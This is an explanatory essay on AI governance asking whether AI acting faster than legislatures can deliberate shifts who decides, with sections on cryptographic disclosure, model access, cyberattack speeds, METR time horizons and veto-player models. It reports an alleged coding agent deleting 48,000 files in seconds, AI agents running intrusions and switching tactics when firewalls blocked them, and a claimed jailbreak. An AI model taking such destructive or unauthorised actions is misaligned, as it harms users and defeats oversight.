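# When AI Acts Faster Than People Can Deliberate: Who Then Decides?

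## What does it mean to say that fast machines take choices away from people?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems trade securities, write and run software, carry out research and help armed forces pick targets, often faster than a legislature, a regulator or the public can weigh what is happening. One argument in AI governance, the field concerned with how societies direct and restrain these systems, is that speed alone can change who makes a decision. Someone else's action can settle the matter while the people with the right to decide are still gathering facts.

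On 5 December 2026, for example, two American AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that scrambles bank transfers, private messages and hospital records so that only the holder of a key can read them. The companies said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers.

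By the time the public heard of this, the companies and the US government had already made most of the choices. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have also brought forward their switch to the new standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. The public timetable is slower. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 moved the US federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (ABC News, 2026) reports that American and British authorities aim to finish by the start of 2031. If everyone keeps to plan, the two companies will have the new protection about three and a half years before the public bodies do.

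Some of what happens in those years will be permanent. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Switching to stronger encryption will not protect messages that adversaries have already copied.

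The companies' choice is hard to fault. An open debate about the weaknesses would have given attackers hints, and the companies went promptly to an elected government. Still, two companies and one government decided how much warning everyone would get, even though people in every country rely on the same mathematics.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

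1. AI systems act faster than the people entitled to decide can deliberate.
2. Some of those actions are costly or impossible to undo.
3. No rule already in force settles the matter.
4. So whoever acts in the interval fixes the outcome.
5. Nobody chose that person or body to do so.

When fast machines take a choice away from people, the effective decision shifts from those entitled to make it to those who act before they can. This is a *transfer of choice*. A parliament in this position keeps all its formal powers but can no longer use them to make a difference. *Deliberation* means the exchange and weighing of reasons, by those entitled to decide, before a decision binds. Depending on the matter, the person or group entitled to decide may be an owner, a military commander or an electorate. A firm that loses its own money through its own trading program has taken no choice from the public,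 as long as the damage is confined to the firm.

Premise 1 is a claim about speeds, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) forecasts a version of it: AI actors "will likely operate much faster than human regulators can respond". It adds that countries which keep to human decision cycles may forgo many of the advantages of AI and struggle to compete. If so, the people entitled to decide will be under pressure to give up deliberating even where they could insist on it. The premise may be true of one field and false of another, so *How large is the gap, and where does it exist?* takes each field separately. *Can people who must approve machine decisions keep up?* tests whether a human approver closes the gap.

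A second case challenges the other premises. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it believed the model could make large AI-powered cyberattacks more likely. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Anthropic handpicked 12 US technology companies for early access and admitted about 40 other organisations, while most European cybersecurity agencies had little contact with the company.

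The European Union had a rule in force, the AI Act, but it may not have applied. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a law firm's analysis, points to the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. CEPA's *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion* also suggests that a closed preview may keep a model outside the Act's scope. Premise 3 is therefore ambiguous. If the gap in the law is an oversight, the argument applies. But the gap may be deliberate. The legislators who wrote the exemption arguably decided that developers should run their own affairs until they put a model on the market, and in that case Anthropic was using a permission that the entitled body had given. *Can the public decide in time, through rules set in advance or AI representatives?* discusses how much such rules can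 settle beforehand.

What followed bears on premises 2 and 4. By 1 June Anthropic was preparing to admit the EU's cybersecurity agency, the first EU body to get access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Anthropic then released a version with added safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. Three days later, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), the US government ordered both models offline worldwide, citing a claimed jailbreak (a way round the safeguards). So a public authority could reverse a release within days, but it could not give the European agencies back the weeks when others were testing the model and they were not. The useful measure here is how hard an action is to undo once others have adapted to it, and a single episode can include both easy and hard reversals.

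The step to premise 4 also requires that more than one outcome was possible. Two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses separately, which suggests that somebody would have found them soon anyway. Neither company can be said to have decided that the world would learn of them, but the companies and the government did decide who would hear first and how much they would hear. *When does acting first amount to deciding?* tests premises 2 and 4 together.

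Premise 5 may be the most awkward, though it looks the simplest. Nobody elected Anthropic to choose who could defend themselves with Mythos, but Europeans didn't elect the government that switched the models off either. Whether a body has a mandate depends on whose interests are at stake, and someone still has to make the decision when the process is slower. *Who gains and who loses when decisions are slowed?* discusses whether they have a better claim to make it.

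### Why deliberation takes time

Suppose a legislature wanted to make a proper decision about the switch to new cryptography. It would first have to gather facts, many of which do not exist yet. Otto reports, for example, that the NSA, in its advisory, tells organisations to draw up an inventory of the algorithms they use. The legislature would also have to hear from those affected, including operators of critical infrastructure who may lack the staff or money to move quickly. It would have to bargain over who pays and who goes first, and give the losers reasons they could accept or at least tolerate.

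Machines can make the first of these tasks much shorter. The others are harder to shorten, because part of their value lies in what happens to the people taking part. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) lists changed preferences, greater empathy and mutual justification among the benefits of deliberation, and argues that all of them require human engagement. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe a similar ideal in the literature on responsible innovation, where deliberation means inviting and listening to wider perspectives from the public and stakeholders. People need some minimum amount of time to listen in this way.

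Some institutional delay, however, involves no deliberation. A bill can wait eight months for a committee slot while nobody considers it. Cutting that kind of delay does not make the decision less legitimate, so the gap between machine speed and considered human judgment is probably smaller than it appears from a legislative calendar.

### Two gaps with different remedies

In an *operating-speed gap*, a running system acts within seconds or hours, before the person responsible can understand and intervene. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports one developer's allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, destroyed that many files in that time, or about 466 a second. The developer had no practical chance to exercise their right to stop the program.

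One usual remedy is to keep a *human in the loop*, who must approve each action. Another is a *human on the loop*, where the system acts unless a person stops it. In either role, a person's control depends on the *decision window*, the time available to accept, change or veto an action before it takes effect. In the alleged incident, the developer would have had about two thousandths of a second per file if he or she had been on the loop. Being in the loop would have removed that limit, but 48,000 approvals at two seconds each take nearly 27 hours, and most people would start clicking through the requests long before the end. That is one form of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately.

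Other remedies have people make the judgment earlier. A *circuit breaker*, which halts a system automatically when its activity reaches a preset level, could have stopped the run at the hundredth deletion. *Advance authorisation*, a human decision about what a system may later do without asking, could have confined the agent to a single folder. Weapons policy has a more demanding standard, *meaningful human control*, which requires that people have enough information, time and authority to make the real decisions about the use of force.

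None of this helps a parliament that has not yet made up its mind. It faces what is known as the *pacing problem*, in which technology changes faster than law and institutions can respond, over months or years. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), a book on the problem, attributes it both to faster science and technology and to slower oversight. More recently, the handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes parliaments, governments and regulators as struggling to keep up with technologies that advance faster than the law. Remedies for this problem include quicker rule-making, regulators with standing powers to act, and *pacing AI development*, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping the advance.

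Writers on AI often treat the two gaps as one. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026), for instance, discusses slow legislation and reviewers who rubber-stamp a fast system's output as parts of one pacing problem. This leads to mismatched remedies, because a statute that takes two years to pass will not interrupt a deletion forty seconds in, and an emergency stop does not help a legislature decide which companies should receive a dangerous model. The gaps do overlap when a remedy for the operating-speed gap needs updating. Somebody has to choose the level at which a circuit breaker trips, and if the technology changes faster than that person revises the level, the pacing problem recurs.

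### Wiener on machines that finish first

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the operating-speed gap more than sixty years ago in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960). He argued against the belief that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted how it weighted positions based on the record of its past games. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

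Wiener granted that people may be able, in principle, to understand any machine they build, but he saw no reason to think they would understand it in less time than the machine takes to finish its task. Human criticism of the machine therefore "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

An off switch does not solve this, as Wiener explained by comparison with locomotor ataxia. A patient with this condition may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand, because no signals convey the position of the limbs. People who can stop a machine but do not learn in time that they should have the same problem. In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt with a stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have ended six months earlier. Control fails even over this long period because the harm builds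 up faster than the owner learns of it, and this relative speed matters more than the machine's speed alone.

Wiener concluded that if people use a machine whose action is too fast and irrevocable for them to interfere, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. This is a case for what would later be called advance authorisation, with a warning that much then depends on the wording. He also saw the same problem whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is slower. Science and political history move so slowly compared with one life that an individual sees only a small part of either, and Wiener doubted that rushing to use new powers was always for the best.

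His article supports premises 1 and 2 but gives little support to premise 5, because the driver and the factory owner in his examples lose control of their own affairs without any rival gaining that control. The political half of the argument came from elsewhere.

### Collingridge on technologies that set hard

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain, argued that avoiding a technology's harms takes two things: knowing that the harms exist or will exist, and being able to change the technology to avoid them. The *Collingridge dilemma* is that people seldom have both at once. Early on, change is easy but nobody knows enough to justify it; "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling read his work as an attempt to give people usually excluded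 from the innovation system more say over its direction.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 designers could easily have changed it, but no one could foresee air pollution or leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see the damage, other technologies depended on the car, so changing it meant changing many of them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political mechanism, in which groups with an interest in keeping the technology gather around it and obstruct control. In the terms of the five premises, reversal cost rises with adoption.

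The dilemma also weakens the argument from speed. A legislature that decides before anyone else acts is like one regulating cars in 1908, when more time to deliberate would not by itself have revealed the problem of leaded petrol. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover mistakes quickly and cheaply and undo the harm at little expense. He advised keeping options open, for example by building many small units instead of a few very large ones.

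Croy objects that this advice relies on the foresight Collingridge had ruled out. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer can't know how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908, nobody could have put a price on monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy also thinks that when a problem is pressing, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, accepting a less flexible path can be at least as reasonable as choosing a more flexible one.

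The objection seems right but incomplete, and Croy also offers a response to it. Prediction comes in degrees. Forecasters could say far more about the electric car in 1990 than anyone could about the car in 1908. There is usually a period when people know something about a technology and can still change course before it becomes entrenched, and tests can lengthen that period. Anthropic and OpenAI give much the same reason for testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. How much of that time anyone outside the two companies gets depends on whom the companies tell.

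## How large is the gap, and where does it exist?

The argument's first premise is that AI systems act faster than the people entitled to decide can deliberate. This compares two speeds, but people who rely on it tend to give a striking number for the machines and none for the institutions. Some of the numbers for machines also measure something other than AI.

### Cyberattacks

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, cite an attacker who moved through a network in 27 seconds and criminal groups that handed over access in 22 seconds. They conclude that a process that requires a person to notice, evaluate, escalate and act cannot intervene in time, and call this "an architectural impossibility".

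Both numbers come from security firms, whose own accounts of them are narrower. The 27 seconds is a *breakout time*, which CrowdStrike (2026), a company that sells protection against such attacks, defines as the time between an intruder's first access and the move to another system. It was the fastest case, while the average for criminal groups in 2025 was 29 minutes. This difference matters for the premise because an analyst on duty can investigate an alert and isolate a computer within half an hour, but not within 27 seconds. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi describe the 27-second case as AI-enabled, but CrowdStrike does not attribute it to AI in its summary of the findings.

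*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that the median time between one group's break-in and its hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in itself, so the drop came from a change in how the criminals work together and did not require faster machines. Only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations involved this kind of hand-off, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

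Kutscher adds that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Intruders that year went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. That is enough time for an attacker to succeed without AI, typing every command by hand.

The evidence from 2026 is stronger. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike traced four attackers between May and August and named Claude Code in all four cases. One attacker compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations, using one agent to pick the next task and another to carry it out. When a firewall or access control blocked the first attempt inside one network, the agent switched tactics within 29 seconds. Seventeen minutes later it had copied five scrambled passwords from the server that manages the network's log-ins. A human defender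 could not have responded to each move as it happened, but someone watching might have had time to cut the server off in those seventeen minutes.

It is harder to say how common such attacks are. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike described 26 cases in thirty days in which AI agents ran intrusions in minutes (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*). By December, the company's chief executive said that almost half of the attacks it tracks are AI-assisted (Thoelcke, 2026, *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*). But "assisted" can cover anything from an autonomous agent to a phishing email polished with a chatbot, and CrowdStrike sells more when its customers are worried. Still, the operating-speed gap in this field is real, and agents are making it more common. Trading programs became faster than their human supervisors much earlier,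 as *What happened in financial markets, where machines already outpace people?* describes.

### How fast the models themselves improve

Legislatures face the pacing problem, so the relevant measure of speed for them is how much AI changes while they deliberate. They seldom have to react to a single machine action.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of this. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They also estimate that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with about every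 seven months in METR's original data from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026).

The 27-hour figure measures task difficulty by how long people take, not how long the model runs. A model also fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length. The doublings are not equal steps, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking them 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

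The measure is also weakest for the longest tasks, because most of their human completion times are estimates. In January 2026 METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, examined how this sort of uncertainty affects the results. It found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. This is reassuring for a comparison with legislatures, which depends much more on how fast the horizons grow than on how long they are.

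In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) raises a more serious doubt about whether the tasks resemble real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicts. If Naam is right, the AI that a legislature has to regulate in practice is changing more slowly than the AI in the benchmarks.

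METR also studied whether AI is speeding up AI research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

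Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump and no change in the underlying pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. So a legislature that wants to know how much time it has must rely on the companies it may be about to regulate, which puts it in a worse position than slowness alone would.

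### How long a law takes

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, and OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, so legislators had to add them during negotiations. They reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, just over 39 months after the proposal.

Even then, most of the law did not apply. Bans on a few practices took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models in August 2025. The main obligations for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The central part of the law would then take effect six and a half to seven and a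 half years after the Commission proposed it.

Thirty-nine months contains almost eleven doublings at METR's current doubling time, and between five and six at the older rate of seven months. At either rate, when Parliament voted on the Act, it was regulating a different technology from the one the Commission had in mind.

The European institutions spent about three years of this time deliberating. The period after August 2024 was mostly to give companies time to comply, and the Commission proposed the postponement largely because the technical standards were late.

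The US Congress has produced less. Its clearest success is the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. Senators introduced the bill in June 2024, it lapsed when that Congress ended, and the president signed a reintroduced version in May 2025. Platforms then had another year to set up a removal procedure. Although the bill was narrow and only two members of the House voted against it, it took 23 months from its introduction to apply in full.

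Broader bills have not got that far. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals for regulating the most advanced models. None was law by 4 December 2026. Most measures in one of them, the SAFE AI Act, would take effect only 18 months after enactment. Congress sometimes decides by rejecting a proposal. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill provision that would have barred states for years from enforcing their own AI laws.

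### Laws passed in days

Legislatures can be much quicker than this. On 9 March 1933, with the country's banks closed, the US Congress received the Emergency Banking Act, passed it and sent it to President Roosevelt, all on the same day. New Zealand's parliament voted to ban most semi-automatic firearms on 10 April 2019, 26 days after the attacks on two mosques in Christchurch. In July 2014 the British Parliament took four days to pass the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act, which kept telephone and internet companies storing customers' records after the EU's highest court struck down the directive that required it.

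These cases show that a legislature can act in the time available, but they are weaker evidence that it can deliberate. The House of Representatives debated the banking bill for about forty minutes, and most members had no printed copy. A year after the British act passed, the High Court held that central parts of it were incompatible with EU law, the kind of defect a longer debate might have caught.

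New Zealand's law looks better considered, probably because much of the thinking had been done years earlier. A government-commissioned review had recommended tight restrictions on military-style semi-automatics in 1997. Similarly, Hoover's outgoing officials had drafted much of the banking act before Roosevelt's team took it up. A legislature can act at emergency speed on a question that people have debated for twenty years, but it has no such debate to draw on for an ability that a model acquired last month.

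All three laws also followed an event that everybody could see. An acceleration that shows up mainly in redacted company data may never produce such an event.

Executive bodies can act quickly without an emergency, as with the US order that took Anthropic's models offline. Enow's *The 30-Day problem* describes a January 2026 Pentagon directive to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Ordinary procurement can take years. Enow takes the directive as a sign that democracies can speed up without dropping oversight. That may be so, but the directive speeds up adoption without giving anyone more time to examine what the military is adopting.

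### A century of change in ten years

So far, machines are much faster than people in a few areas, and institutions are slow, though some are faster than others. The stronger claim is about the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

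Their reasoning starts from growth rates. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would increase the number of AI "researchers" that companies could run about 25-fold a year. This growth hardly matters while AI contributes little to research, but once the AI effort equals the human effort, total research effort starts to grow at close to the AI's rate.

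To convey what that would be like, they imagine that everything from 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in the middle of 1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. People walk on the moon in 1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted thirteen days in 1962, is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the real negotiations and later wrote that with only twenty-four hours to decide, the US government would probably have taken a different and much riskier course.

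The compressed century matters, though, only if technology speeds up and people do not. If Kennedy's advisers also talked, slept and changed their minds ten times faster, they would give each event as much thought as before, and history would run the same way in less time, as MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves point out.

They therefore offer an equivalent case in which technology advances at its actual pace, but everyone is awake for only 100 minutes a day. A person who is normally awake for 1,000 minutes a day has about 217 waking hours in thirteen days. At 100 minutes a day, that person would have about 22, which is less than the single day that worried Robert Kennedy.

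The general relation is simple. Suppose events come *a* times as fast as before and people deliberate *d* times as fast. The deliberation available for each event then changes by the factor

*d* / *a*.

When *a* and *d* are both 10, the factor is 1 and each decision gets as much thought as before. In the thought experiment, *a* is 10 and *d* is 1, so each decision gets a tenth of the thought. If AI advisers made officials three times as quick at gathering facts and comparing options, each would get three tenths. METR's central estimate for Anthropic puts *a* at about 2, so a legislature would have to deliberate twice as fast to give each step in AI the attention it gave before. With the estimate that includes all developers, it would have to deliberate 40% faster. Both estimates are much smaller than 10, and they cover only AI capabilities, while MacAskill and Moorhouse are discussing technology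 in general.

The ratio measures only change from a starting point, and nobody has shown that legislatures gave new technology enough attention at that point.

### What stays slow

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the acceleration would also be uneven across research fields. They expect it to be greatest in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development.

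Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows how strong this limit can be. The company settled the design about two days after scientists in China published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the US regulator authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Manufacture, animal tests, a trial with 30,000 volunteers and the regulator's review filled the eleven months between. A machine that produced the design instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time. Immune systems would still have taken weeks to respond, and the trial would still have had to wait for some of the volunteers to fall ill. Building a power station is limited in a similar way, because concrete has to set and neighbours have a right to object.

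Such physical limits may also slow AI research itself, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest version of this view, that extra research labour would hardly help. It leaves open a bottleneck that takes effect later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, are more confident. They now forecast that AI will outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress.

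Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan raise the broadest objection to the premise in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), where they argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects. They call the technology transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But a hospital that buys a better model still has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. If AI's effects arrive only as fast as organisations can make such changes, a legislature has about as long to consider them as it had with earlier technologies.

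They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and independent evidence supports this. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the acceleration it measured is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify the answer. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Much of what holds organisations back is similarly open-ended work.

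The objection is right about a large part of the economy, and it is a reason to doubt any single figure for the gap. But it applies only where an effect depends on many people changing what they do. The attacker in Argentina did not need the hospitals to reorganise. Anthropic's choice of who could test Mythos took effect at once, and the excluded security agencies gained no extra time from the slow spread of AI through European workplaces.

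Early decisions can also go unnoticed when their effects are slow. In a few months, a company may train a model, choose its safeguards and decide who gets access, while the consequences may take ten years to spread through society. Slow diffusion therefore does not resolve the Collingridge dilemma.

Premise 1 is therefore true of only some fields. The table compares fields as of December 2026, using the figures above where they exist and rough order-of-magnitude estimates elsewhere.

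| Domain | Machine time | Human or institutional time | Is the gap real today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 29 minutes on average to reach a second system in 2025; 27 seconds at the fastest | Minutes to hours for an analyst to respond; a median of 14 days to notice an intruder | Yes for the fastest attacks. In many others, late detection does more harm than speed |
| AI agents working on a user's files | Hundreds of actions a second in the alleged Claude Code deletion | Seconds for each approval | Yes |
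| Securities trading | Small fractions of a second | Seconds to minutes for a supervisor | Yes, and it predates current AI |
| Military targeting | Seconds to minutes for a recommendation | Minutes to days for legal and command review | It depends on the weapon and the rules for its use (see *What does "meaningful human control" of weapons require, and does it leave time to decide?*) |
| Development of advanced AI | Task length doubles about every 3.6 months | 39 months for the AI Act to enter into force; days for an emergency order | Yes, but its size is uncertain and much of the evidence is secret |
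| Use of AI in workplaces | Months between major models | Years to reorganise firms and to change employment law | Smaller than it looks, because the effects also arrive slowly |
| New medicines | Days to design some candidates | Eleven months for trials and approval in an emergency; usually many years | No. Trials hold back the technology and give regulators time |
| Power stations and data centres | Hours to days for some design work | Years for permits and construction | Mostly no |

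## When does acting first amount to deciding?

Acting before a legislature does not always settle the matter. President Barack Obama acted on immigration without Congress twice, and only the first action lasted. In June 2012, his administration began offering work permits and protection from deportation to people who had come to the United States illegally as children. In 2014, he asked Congress for broader reform. *The Dual Executive*, a book on the presidency, recounts that the House of Representatives produced no bill and that Obama then decided to act alone. He announced similar protection for several million parents of citizens and permanent residents.

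A federal judge blocked the second programme in February 2015, before officials had accepted any applications, and the next administration dropped it in 2017 with little disruption. That administration then tried to end the first programme too. By then about 700,000 people had enrolled, and many had taken jobs or started degrees that depended on it. In 2020 the Supreme Court blocked the attempt, partly because officials had not considered how much people relied on the programme.

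The comparison is imperfect because the two programmes differed in size and faced different legal challenges, but the one that survived was the one people had had time to build their lives around.

### Why a legislature may be unable to undo a first move

Political scientists have a theory of such cases, which they first developed to explain the opposite, why Congress leaves so many unpopular policies alone. Keith Krehbiel argued in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) that a simple majority is seldom enough to pass a law. Sixty of the hundred senators must usually agree to end debate, and two thirds of both houses must agree to override a president's veto. If an existing policy lies between the positions of the legislators whose votes decide whether these thresholds are met, any change will lose one of those votes, and the policy stays. George Tsebelis extended the idea to other political systems in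 *Veto Players* (2002). A *veto player* is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. The further apart the veto players' positions are, the more policies they will be unable to change.

In Krehbiel's model, legislators move first. Moe and Howell (1999), in *The presidential power of unilateral action*, drew attention to the president's ability to make law alone, and Howell, in *Power without Persuasion* (2003), worked out the consequences. Foster (2019), in *Intra Party Competition and Presidential Unilateral Action*, describes the book as reversing Krehbiel's model, so that the president moves first and the others have to respond. Congress then needs the same large majorities to undo an order as it would have needed to pass its own law.

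Suppose policy on releasing a risky kind of AI model is a point on a line from 0 (no releases) to 1 (no restrictions). Any change requires the consent of two legislators, one who favours 0.40 and one who favours 0.60. Each prefers whatever is closer to their own position. Practice stands at 0.45 until a company releases a model in a way that moves it to 0.58.

The member at 0.40 wants to go back to 0.45, but the member at 0.60 much prefers 0.58 and refuses. Before the release, the member at 0.40 could have vetoed a bill that moved policy from 0.45 to 0.58. Now the member at 0.60 can veto a bill that moves it back, so the veto protects the company's choice even though the voting rules haven't changed.

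The same is true of any point from 0.40 to 0.60. A choice of 0.80 would be less safe for the company, because both members prefer 0.55, for example, and could agree on it instead. If the company's favourite is 0.80, its best move is probably to stop at 0.60. The slower body therefore has some influence even when it does nothing, as long as the fast actor expects it to respond to anything more extreme.

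Now suppose that undoing the release costs each member the equivalent of 0.10 on the same scale, because customers complain or firms demand compensation. The member at 0.40 will agree to a change only if it brings policy more than 0.10 closer to 0.40. If policy is already at 0.30, no change can do that. By the same reasoning, the member at 0.60 will not agree to move a policy that stands at 0.70. The protected range has grown from 0.40–0.60 to 0.30–0.70, which is twice as wide. If the outermost veto players stand at *L* and *R*, and reversal costs each of them *c*, the protected range runs from

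*L* − *c* to *R* + *c*.

So either disagreement or reversal cost can take a choice away from the legislature. A divided legislature can lose a choice even when reversal is free, while a united one, with both members at 0.50, loses nothing unless reversal is costly. A fast actor can also increase *c* on purpose, by signing up customers quickly or getting other firms to build on its product. The company that wants 0.80 can get it by raising *c* to 0.20.

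Presidents are an imperfect model for companies, though. A president's order changes the law, while a company changes only the circumstances, and a legislature may be able to regulate what happens next without undoing anything. Acting alone also hurts presidents with voters. *Unilateral Inaction* reports survey experiments across three policy areas in which Americans responded worse to a president who acted alone than to one who accepted the existing policy, even when they agreed with the president about the policy. Companies do not stand for election, so they have less to fear from this reaction.

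A legislature's silence may be a choice rather than a defeat. Foster asks why Congress so often did not legislate first, when it might have won something in return. Some legislators may prefer to let a president take the blame, in which case they have given the choice away. The threat of a first move can also push a legislature into deciding. *Anticipating unilateralism* (2020) describes how Congress had exempted farm products from wartime price controls in 1942. On 7 September, President Roosevelt demanded new legislation by 1 October and threatened to act alone if Congress refused. Congress passed the legislation he wanted. It made the decision itself, but with less than four weeks to think and knowing what would happen if it refused.

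### What waiting is worth

A legislature that has lost its choice has also lost the chance to learn something before anyone acts. In a 1974 article on the development of natural areas, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how to value that chance. Someone who develops a valley now cannot use anything people learn about it later, and Arrow and Fisher argued that this loss belongs among the costs of development.

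Take an irreversible action that will turn out to be worth either +60 or −40, with equal chance. Acting now is worth, on average,

½ × 60 − ½ × 40 = 10.

Waiting costs 5 and reveals which result to expect. The actor then goes ahead only if the news is good, so waiting is worth

½ × 60 + ½ × 0 − 5 = 25.

Acting today looks worthwhile, but waiting is better unless a rival is likely to act first and leave nothing. If the probability of that is *p*, waiting is worth 25 × (1 − *p*), which is more than the 10 from acting today only when *p* is below 0.6. This assumes that an actor who loses to a rival has not already spent the 5. If it has, the threshold falls to 0.5.

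Other changes to the example matter at least as much as a rival does:

| Change to the example | Acting now is worth | Waiting is worth | Waiting is better when |
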